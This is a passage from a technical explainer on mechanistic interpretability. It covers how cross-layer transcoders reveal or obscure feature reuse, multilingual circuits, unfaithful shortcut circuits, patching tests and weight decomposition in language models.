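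Translations are a useful test of reuse because they can have the same meaning without sharing any words. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had a similar structure, with shared features for "small", for antonyms and for "large", and separate features that selected the output language.

The researchers separately changed the operation, the word it applied to, and the language. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", also from English, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

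The synonym features had to be about four times as strong as in the English prompt to change the answer. Such strong interventions can push a model into unusual states, which weakens the evidence somewhat. But the required strength was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if the features act through the same later components in each.

Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. The antonym features seem to act mainly by changing which positions attention heads attend to. The graphs are meant to show that the model reuses the same operation, but they leave out this step, which is a central part of it.

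A broader experiment compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each layer, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and features near the beginning and end were mostly specific to one language. Haiku had more overlap than the 18-layer model, especially for the language pairs that do not share an alphabet, English-Chinese and French-Chinese.

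English still has a special role in Haiku. The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to English output words than to words in other languages. The researchers describe Haiku's representation as multilingual, with English as the default output.

### Models trained on different language mixtures

English might have this role because it dominates the training data, and the shared features might also depend on that dominance. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the data, and the other four languages split the rest equally. The researchers also trained one model without English.

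The researchers then trained CLTs on these models and calculated how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the five languages. If $p_l$ is the share of a feature's active text sequences that are in language $l$, the multilingual score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in only two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

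In the 12-layer models, scores rose towards the middle layers and fell again near the output, whatever the share of English. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so shared features don't require English as an internal intermediate language. The pattern was absent from the 4-layer models, so Harrasse and colleagues' description of it as a fundamental property of the architecture seems too strong. They suggest that a model may need a minimum size for it to emerge.

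The circuits that predicted prepositions and determiners, however, remained largely specific to one language, which makes sense because the use of these words depends on each language's grammar.

A feature with a high score is active in several languages but may not do the same thing in each. In the first layers, some features respond mainly to one token and occasionally to unrelated tokens in other languages, which raises their score. Harrasse and colleagues reduced this problem by using only the 100 sequences on which each feature was most active.

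Their overlap figures for language-specific features are harder to interpret. They report that 77–84% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English, but their definition requires at least half of a feature's active sequences to be in its language. A feature could be specific to two languages only if its active sequences were split exactly in half between them, so the reported figures cannot measure overlap under that definition.

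Shared operations may also fail in some languages because prompts in those languages do not activate the needed features. In the study's model trained on 90% English, the Arabic prompt for the opposite of "men" did not activate a group of features for "men and women" that prompts in most other languages did. Strengthening this group and weakening the features that copied "men" produced the right answer. Tokenization may contribute to such failures, because the tokenizer splits Arabic words into fragments that activate the relevant features less strongly.

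### Attention heads and neurons shared between tasks

Researchers found reuse before CLTs existed. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, then says Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model should fill in "Matthew". In the other, a prompt lists objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one.

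Both tasks require the model to choose one word from the context and copy it. In the names task, some attention heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice, and others use this to steer the copying heads away from that name. In the colours task, the model also detects a repeated word, the object's name, but uses the repetition to steer the copying heads towards the right colour.

The two circuits shared 25 attention heads. Four others belonged only to the names task and three only to the colours task, so the overlap was 25 out of 32, or 78%. Not all pairs of tasks overlap this much. A circuit that other researchers found for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small shared essentially no heads with the names circuit in that model.

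GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. The heads that steer copying away from a wrong name were active on these questions too, but they spread their signal over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the names task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads responded as expected from the names circuit, so the heads seem to work together the same way in both tasks.

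However, an attention head is large enough to do several unrelated things, so two tasks may use the same head for different operations. Merullo and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap, which depends on how many heads one counts as part of a circuit.

Later results are mixed. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that Nainani and colleagues found the model reused the known circuit on variants of the names prompt but added connections to the circuit's inputs. The 2026 paper also tested whether heads selected on symbolic problems mattered for versions in ordinary language, and found partial reuse. Both versions called for a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may have helped weigh the evidence or only helped produce the answer.

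Results for arithmetic are similar. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), De Varda and colleagues compared the circuits that 13 models use for sums written in digits and in words. They measured overlap by taking the most important 1% of units for each format and dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
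|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 between two sets of equal size means that they share about a quarter of their units. That is far more than the 1% expected by chance, but most of the units still differ. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), while the trend in Italian was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, generally better training could explain both higher overlap and higher accuracy.

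*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) may explain why the overlap is only partial. It ranks neurons by their importance for symbolic sums, for computer code and for word problems. The three rankings overlap most when only a small set of top neurons is compared, and less as the set grows. The model seems to use a small group of neurons for arithmetic in all three formats, and many less important neurons for only one format each.

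### Reading reuse from the weights

Comparing prompts can reveal reuse only on the prompts that someone thought to compare. The weights of a CLT offer a more general approach. The virtual weight between two CLT features is the dot product of the later feature's encoder with the sum of the decoders that the earlier feature writes before that layer:

$$V_{ij} = \left(\sum_{m=\ell_i}^{\ell_j-1} d_i^{\,\ell_i\to m}\right)\cdot e_j$$

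Here feature $i$ reads at layer $\ell_i$ and feature $j$ at the later layer $\ell_j$. As with per-layer transcoders, this number is the same for every prompt. It can show, for instance, that features for "ends in 5" receive input from the lookups for both 6+9 and 7+8, even though no single sum uses both.

The difficulty is interference, a side effect of superposition. Some features overlap a lot by accident, which produces a large positive weight between them, but that weight has no effect if the two features are never active on the same text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

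They also examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of the most extreme positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, connected features that were never active together. This suggests interference but does not prove it, because some of these pairs might be active together in a larger sample.

One solution is to study a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues restricted the weights to features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Another is to weight each connection by how often the features occur together. They call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

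$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the activations of the two features, and the averages run over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of the source feature $i$, with more weight on tokens where the target feature $j$ is strongly active. This gives less influence to weak activations, which often have no clear meaning.

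The next table applies the formula to four hypothetical sources for one target.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevant in some contexts | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Active and strong almost everywhere | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Suppresses the target completely | −3 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes the unrelated feature. For the game feature, it also removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one with a feature for Ultimate frisbee. But in the table, it ranks the feature that is active almost everywhere, whose virtual weight is close to zero, above the relevant one. In practice, Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with high TWERA values.

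The last row shows a different fault. A feature that always switches the target off is never active at the same time as the target, so TWERA does not distinguish this real and important connection from an accidental one. The formula also covers only the direct route through the residual stream, so it leaves out connections through attention. TWERA is better at finding candidates for reuse than at measuring how much one feature affects another.

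### A word without a feature of its own

If dictionaries captured reuse well, an operation as simple as producing a particular word should have one feature that is active whenever the model is about to produce that word. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and features were less general in larger CLTs.

A feature that detects 90% of suitable contexts, with independent misses, would be active on all twelve prompts only 28% of the time ($0.9^{12}$). Because the test is so strict, the loss of generality in larger CLTs is more informative than the absence of a feature that passes it.

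A single unit can add up different kinds of evidence for "during" and become active when any of them is strong enough. The architecture therefore allows a general feature for this word, although it prevents one for sums ending in 5, so the parallelogram constraint doesn't explain this result.

Training for sparsity is a better explanation, as it was for the narrow features in the greater-than task. For example, one feature for "during" in texts about wars can replace two features, a general one for "during" and one for war. A larger dictionary has more room for such specialised features, and researchers call this feature splitting.

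In a related problem called feature absorption, a general feature is inactive in some cases it should cover because more specialised features activate instead. For example, a feature for US cities might be inactive for New York and Los Angeles because each has its own feature.

Training a larger CLT on Haiku doesn't change Haiku, so the loss of generality must come from the dictionary. But this doesn't show that Haiku has a single operation for "during", because the smaller CLTs may have merged several operations that they had too few features to separate.

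Heads and neurons are more independent evidence because a dictionary can't split them. In the arithmetic studies, they suggest that models combine a shared core with many components that serve only one format. One could test "during" similarly by finding the neurons that most support it in texts about wars and disabling them in texts about surgery. If the word became much less likely there too, the separate features would probably be parts of one operation. If its probability changed little, that would suggest that the model itself uses different operations, although self-repair could also hide the effect.

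Supernodes can regroup split features on one prompt, but they are poor units for studying reuse because different members may be active on different prompts. Smaller CLTs have more general features but capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues expect that a solution will need multi-level dictionaries, so that a general feature for "during" can exist alongside the specialised ones. Matryoshka SAEs are one such proposal, while "meta-SAEs" are instead meant to unify related features after training.

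## When merging features hides real steps

Merging features across layers can make a model look simpler than it is, whereas splitting one operation into many features makes it look more complicated. For example, a model might answer the earlier question about the currency of the country whose capital is Copenhagen by finding Denmark at layer 4 and the krone at layer 9. A CLT could instead learn a feature at layer 1 that reads "Copenhagen" and writes "krone" directly to the MLP output at layer 9.

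In an attribution graph, this feature would have one edge to the answer. It would have the same edge if layer 1 had actually written "krone" to the residual stream and the signal had stayed there. A feature that persists over ten layers can therefore look the same as a shortcut that jumps over nine, although only the shortcut hides a step.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the usual training loss encourages such shortcuts. It starts with a model simple enough for the researchers to set every weight by hand, so they know its real steps.

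### A Boolean model with two steps

The model takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the expression is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, which happens for 4 of the 16 possible inputs.

There are two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

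If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If they agree, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of these nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 inputs, with 32 CLT features per layer. Both kinds of transcoder reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features predicted $i$ through their second decoders. The PLTs kept both steps, and the second step read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

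The CLT had effectively learned a lookup table. Four of its features represented the four true combinations, and another four detected pairs that agreed. A simplified version shows why one layer is enough for these inputs. The feature $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 when the inputs are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and 0 for the other 15 combinations. Three similar features cover the other true cases, and the sum of all four equals $i$ on every input. The parallelogram constraint allows this because it limits what a single feature can detect, and this solution adds four features together.

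The simplified table fails on inputs outside the training set. If $a=1.5$, $b=-1.5$ and $c=d=1$, the original model has $e=2$ and therefore $i=1$, while all four lookup features are 0.

### Why the loss favours shortcuts

A CLT could always learn the layered description instead of skipping steps, because per-layer transcoders, as Chatzoudis and colleagues describe them, are a special case of CLTs in which features write only to their own layer. Whether it does depends on the loss, which rewards accurate MLP outputs and few active features but has no term for intermediate steps.

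The loss charges each feature for the joined length of its decoders. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. Its joined decoder has length

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+\cdots+1^2}=\sqrt{9}=3$$

so the feature costs 3, if we ignore the tanh function in the penalty. Nine separate features that each write to one layer cost 9. For $n$ layers, the costs are $\sqrt{n}$ and $n$.

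The tanh function increases the advantage of merging because it caps each feature's penalty at 1. With $\kappa=1$, the merged feature has a penalty of $\tanh(3)\approx1.0$, while the nine separate ones have a total penalty of $9\tanh(1)\approx6.9$. A TopK CLT limits the number of active features instead of penalising them, so additional decoders do not count towards the limit.

This reduction is the same whether the nine layers repeat one operation or perform nine different ones, because the feature only has to predict their outputs well enough on the training texts.

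Shortcuts can require many more features, because a shallow network often needs many more units than a deep one. If the Boolean model had ten pairs of inputs instead of two, it would need 20 neurons in its first layer and one in its second, while a lookup table would need a feature for each of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ true combinations. A CLT has a limited number of features, so it might learn the real steps instead. But the penalty counts only active features, and just one of the 1,024 would be active at a time. Shortcuts should therefore be most likely for inputs that occur often enough to justify their own features.

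### Signs of shortcuts in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If CLTs move work into early features, fewer features should be active in later layers. The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens of web text. They gave each transcoder 10,000 features per layer and aimed for 12–15 of them to be active in each layer.

In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. To check whether the first layer was just harder to describe, the researchers also trained PLTs with a loss summed over all layers. The PLTs had similar numbers of active features throughout the model.

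However, correct merging would produce the same pattern. If five layers really share one operation, one feature at the first layer can replace four later ones. The pattern also doesn't always appear. The Cross-Layer TopK method of Zhuo and colleagues assigned most active features to the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base.

The researchers then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on an equal mix of memorised passages, hand-written examples and ordinary sentences. They report using 60 prompts in one part of their write-up and 45 in another. For each graph, they added up the positive edges from features in the first layer, the first two layers, and so on, as a share of the total contribution to the most likely next token.

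The share grew roughly in proportion to depth with PLTs, whereas features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of it with the CLT. Some difference is unavoidable because the calculation assigns everything a feature writes to the layer where the feature reads, so if a feature at layer 1 predicts what the MLP at layer 20 writes, its contribution counts towards layer 1. The comparison also used public transcoders from different groups, so differences in training may have contributed.

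### The MIT licence

A case study shows how much the choice of transcoder can affect an explanation. The widely used MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". After "and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability.

The PLT graph has two important groups of late features. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more present-tense verbs, such as "edit" and "build". Together they favour "sell". On this account, Gemma applies general grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised text.

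The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell", and another that is active at every comma in this list. But these connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the features for lists of verbs. Judging by this graph, Gemma simply looks up a passage it has memorised.

To check whether the verb features were general, the researchers generated 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Steering the features with a factor of −0.7 made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence, it shifted predictions towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

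This is good evidence that the features affect verb forms in Gemma itself and that the CLT missed something useful. It is weaker evidence that the training loss caused the omission. A commenter on the write-up pointed out that this CLT may just have failed to learn one feature. The researchers also report, without explaining why, that CLTs do badly on memorised passages, so this prompt may be unusually hard.

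### Per-layer transcoders can also be wrong

The argument from the licence case assumes that the PLTs are the better guide, but nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. The CLT's account, in which the model memorises the passage, could be correct, and the PLTs could be adding steps that don't exist. A toy model from Anthropic shows that a single-layer transcoder can also represent a mechanism that the underlying model doesn't have.

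Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer that turns every number in its input into its absolute value:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs easily learned these two features for each number. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder responded by learning a feature for this particular input $p$,

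$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The original layer has no special treatment for $p$. But the transcoder can describe $p$ with one active feature instead of three, so the sparsity penalty rewards it for memorising an input that occurs often enough.

A small change to the input exposes the false mechanism. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, which gives the right output for $p$. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the original layer raises only the first output. The transcoder raises all three outputs by 0.1 because they all depend on the same feature.

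Olah's proposed remedy compares the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. Near $p$, the original layer's Jacobian for the first three positions is the identity matrix, while the transcoder's is a matrix full of ones. Olah added the penalty

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

which adds up the squared differences between the entries. This removed the feature for $p$, though the features for the three individual numbers remained slightly distorted. It may be unwise to demand an exact match in real models, because superposition adds many small entries to the Jacobian that don't correspond to the feature in use. Olah calls the whole note very preliminary.

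Olah also argues that training a transcoder to match each layer's output limits how far its computation can differ from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably using the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder has to match the MLP output at every layer, but it can predict a later output without using the earlier ones. In the Boolean model, it matched both the earlier and later outputs but left out the connection between them.

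### Does a correct shortcut matter?

One commenter objected that a single layer can compute the Boolean function correctly, so it may not matter that the CLT found a one-layer solution. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to explain how the original model solved the task, and the original used two steps.

Another commenter cared about hidden steps only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on values other than 1 and −1. The researchers agreed that this would be useful, but they regard faithfulness as a stronger requirement than correct predictions. For example, two programs could give the same answer to every multiplication problem even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school.

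The right standard depends on the question. A shortcut with the right outputs is enough to predict an answer, but not to predict what happens when someone changes the model partway through, such as by editing its knowledge of Denmark in the currency example. That edit might change the model's answer, but it wouldn't affect the shortcut from "Copenhagen" to "krone".

### Changing a merged feature without counting it twice

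Researchers test a graph by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether the predicted effects follow. Inserting a merged feature can count its effect twice, as shown earlier, and removing one can do the same. In the earlier amplification chain, three layers write $2c$, $c$ and $1.5c$, and one CLT feature predicts all three outputs.

Suppose someone tries to remove this feature by subtracting its decoders as the model runs. After layer 1, the strength of $c$ is 0. Layer 2 now has nothing to amplify, so it writes nothing, but the intervention still subtracts $c$, which brings the strength to −1. Layer 3 also writes nothing, and the intervention subtracts another $1.5c$. The final strength is −2.5 instead of 0.

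Ameisen and colleagues' remedy, which they call constrained patching, holds the altered MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. In the example, all three MLP outputs become 0, and so does the final strength.

If the three layers instead work in parallel and each write $1.5c$, simple subtraction also gives 0. The merged feature then has three decoders of $1.5c$, and subtracting them exactly cancels what each layer still writes. A difference between the two methods could therefore indicate that later layers depend on earlier ones.

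However, constrained patching imposes the CLT's account of what each MLP writes within the patched layers, so a patch that covers layers 2 and 3 cannot reveal whether layer 3 needs a result from layer 2. The choice of the last patched layer also affects the result. In the "DAG" example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features in layer 13 and above, so a patch that extends over those layers has less effect on the answer. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several end points and used the one with the largest effect.

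Iterative patching is an alternative that recalculates the features inside the patched range, so it includes their effects on one another. But errors can accumulate through repeated encoding and decoding. Inside that range, the method also uses the replacement model's computation, whose accuracy is in question.

### Anthropic's perturbation tests

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The measured effects and calculated influences had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that they ranked all pairs of features in the same order. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

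This is encouraging, but merging could still hide steps. Each patch covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so a skipped step within those layers could go unnoticed. An average over many features could also be high even if a few important shortcuts were wrong.

Another test compares the whole replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues fitted the replacement model to a prompt. With attention patterns frozen in both models, they made the same change in each and measured how the residual streams responded. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

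At a cosine of 0.8, the error is at least $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so the size of the response was roughly right at first and most of the error came from its direction. From layer to layer, the direction became gradually less accurate, while the size could become extremely inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation contributes to this, because the replacement model can't rescale the stream as it grows.

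PLTs gave broadly similar results. Their error was lower than that of CLTs one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues think this may reflect the shorter paths through a CLT. These tests therefore don't show that merging makes a transcoder less faithful on average. Both kinds of transcoder predicted nearby effects much better than distant ones, so long chains in a graph need separate tests.

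### Breaking the link between layers

The Boolean study proposes a more specific test for whether to merge two features, in which researchers block what the later layer receives from the earlier one and leave the rest of the model intact. Deleting a whole layer would be less informative because it would also remove that layer's own contribution to the answer.

In the Copenhagen example, they would subtract what layer 1 wrote from the input to the MLPs at layers 2 and 3, but keep it in the stream for the final output. If the layers work in parallel, the strength of $c$ still reaches 4.5. If they form an amplification chain, layers 2 and 3 have nothing to amplify, so the strength stays at 2. In a multi-step circuit that turns $c$ into $d$ for "Denmark", the later layer doesn't write $d$.

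In the same test on the Boolean model, removing $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ makes the second neuron output 0 for every input. The CLT predicts no change, because it computes the second-layer output directly from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

As a simpler check, the researchers also suggest testing whether the earlier layer writes in a direction largely perpendicular to the later layer's output. If it does, and the later layer transforms what the earlier one wrote, they regard this as unambiguous evidence of a multi-step circuit. Perpendicular directions alone aren't enough, because the capital marker and the Denmark lookup in the earlier toy model also write in perpendicular directions, but neither depends on the other.

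Cutting the link is easy in the Boolean model, where every value has its own direction. In a language model, features overlap, so subtracting one also removes part of others. Attention can carry the same information by another route, and self-repair can mask the effect of the cut. The test would also have to cover many texts, because two layers may depend on each other for some prompts and work in parallel for others.

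### Possible changes to CLTs

The simplest proposal is to penalise the length of each of a feature's decoders separately and add up the penalties. A feature that writes to nine layers would then have a penalty of 9, the same as nine separate features. The researchers consider this the most promising change to try first.

Someone who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. The decoder lengths varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh function.

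The tanh function may explain why the change had so little effect. If the lengths are added before tanh is applied, the merged feature has a penalty of $\tanh(9)\approx1$, while nine separate features still have a total penalty of about 6.9. Applying tanh to each layer's length first would give 6.9 in both cases. Even then, the loss would be the same for a shortcut as for the real steps. In the Boolean model, a first-layer lookup feature that writes $i$ would have the same penalty as a second-layer feature that writes $i$.

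Another option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. The limit would prevent the longest jumps, but not the one in the Boolean model, where the skipped step is in the next layer. It would also split a long amplification chain into several features.

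The researchers also suggest penalising large differences in the number of active features between layers. This could make the CLT learn spurious features for layers that do little. A more direct approach would reward features that track the activity of real neurons.

Olah's Jacobian matching could serve a similar purpose. When the Boolean expression is true, a small increase in $e$ raises $i$ by the same amount, but the CLT's second-layer output doesn't depend on $e$. Penalising this difference would favour a CLT that uses a second-layer feature.

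| Change | Tests reported by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate penalty for each layer's decoder | Informal test on Qwen 3, with little effect on the spread of active features |
| Decoders only for nearby layers | Tried in a crosscoder by Lindsey and colleagues, but not as a remedy for skipped steps |
| Penalty for uneven numbers of active features | Proposed without a test |
| Reward for tracking real neurons | Proposed without a test |
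| Jacobian matching | Worked in Olah's single-layer toy model |

### Decomposing the weights instead

Another approach takes apart the model's own weights, so there is no separate network that could learn different steps from the model's. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two early versions. The first split a network into components that were each as large as the network itself. The second used much simpler components, which made the method more practical.

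Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete, though small, language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}$$

in which each piece responds to one direction in its input, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. A remainder term makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A separate network estimates which pieces are necessary at each token. The others should be removable in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. During training, an adversarial procedure searches for combinations that break this rule.

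These requirements make it harder to skip a step. In the Boolean model, the pieces for layer 2 would have to add up to the real weights of that layer's neuron. Removing them when the expression is true would change the answer, so the method should mark at least some of them as necessary. It couldn't attribute their computation to layer 1, because layer 1 has no weights that write $i$.

Each piece belongs to a single matrix, so by default the method shows a repeated operation more than once. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group pieces from different matrices when the model tends to need them at the same tokens. Such a group could span several layers and still record what each layer does. But the researchers rarely used this grouping in their analyses, and it misses operations whose parts work at different token positions.

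If two pieces were completely redundant, so that either alone was enough for an answer, the method could mark just one as necessary and leave the other out of the explanation. This is less of a risk when three layers each supply part of a signal, because removing any of them would weaken the signal.

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues divided its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 pieces were necessary at each token. Using only the pieces the method marked as at least slightly necessary raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94.

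They also compared the weight decomposition with PLTs and CLTs by using each method to replace all four MLPs. With each method's standard training, the weight decomposition had a better balance between accuracy and the number of active units. It no longer had a clear advantage when they trained and tested the methods on a range of objectives, although the transcoders adapted more narrowly to the objective used in training.

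The weight decomposition was much less prone to feature splitting than PLTs and CLTs. When the number of available pieces was varied from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at about 6,500–7,000 by this test's measure. The number of features PLTs and CLTs used grew almost in proportion to the size of their dictionaries. Training discourages the weight decomposition from splitting one operation into many specialised copies, because turning on the supposedly unnecessary copies would make the output too large.

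Attention matrices can be decomposed in the same way. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing their interaction greatly reduced this attention in all of those heads. The method can thus represent an operation shared between heads as one pair of pieces, which attribution graphs with frozen attention cannot do.

The evidence that the method is faithful still has limits. Bushnaq and colleagues used a search to find harmful combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces, and measured how far the output moved. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of these pieces matter a great deal. The researchers don't think the method needs to resist such searches completely, because the harmful combinations may be extremely rare, but they would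 like it to be more robust.

Later work tries to reduce the computation needed for weight decomposition and make it easier to apply. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that a model uses for a chosen set of texts. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traces connections between matrices, heads and layers, and applies this to completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once, as in the earlier example with Matthew and Robert. Removing one pair of query and key components from the weights greatly weakened the attention pattern that helps the model avoid the repeated name. Some other components still seemed to combine several mechanisms and may need a finer decomposition.
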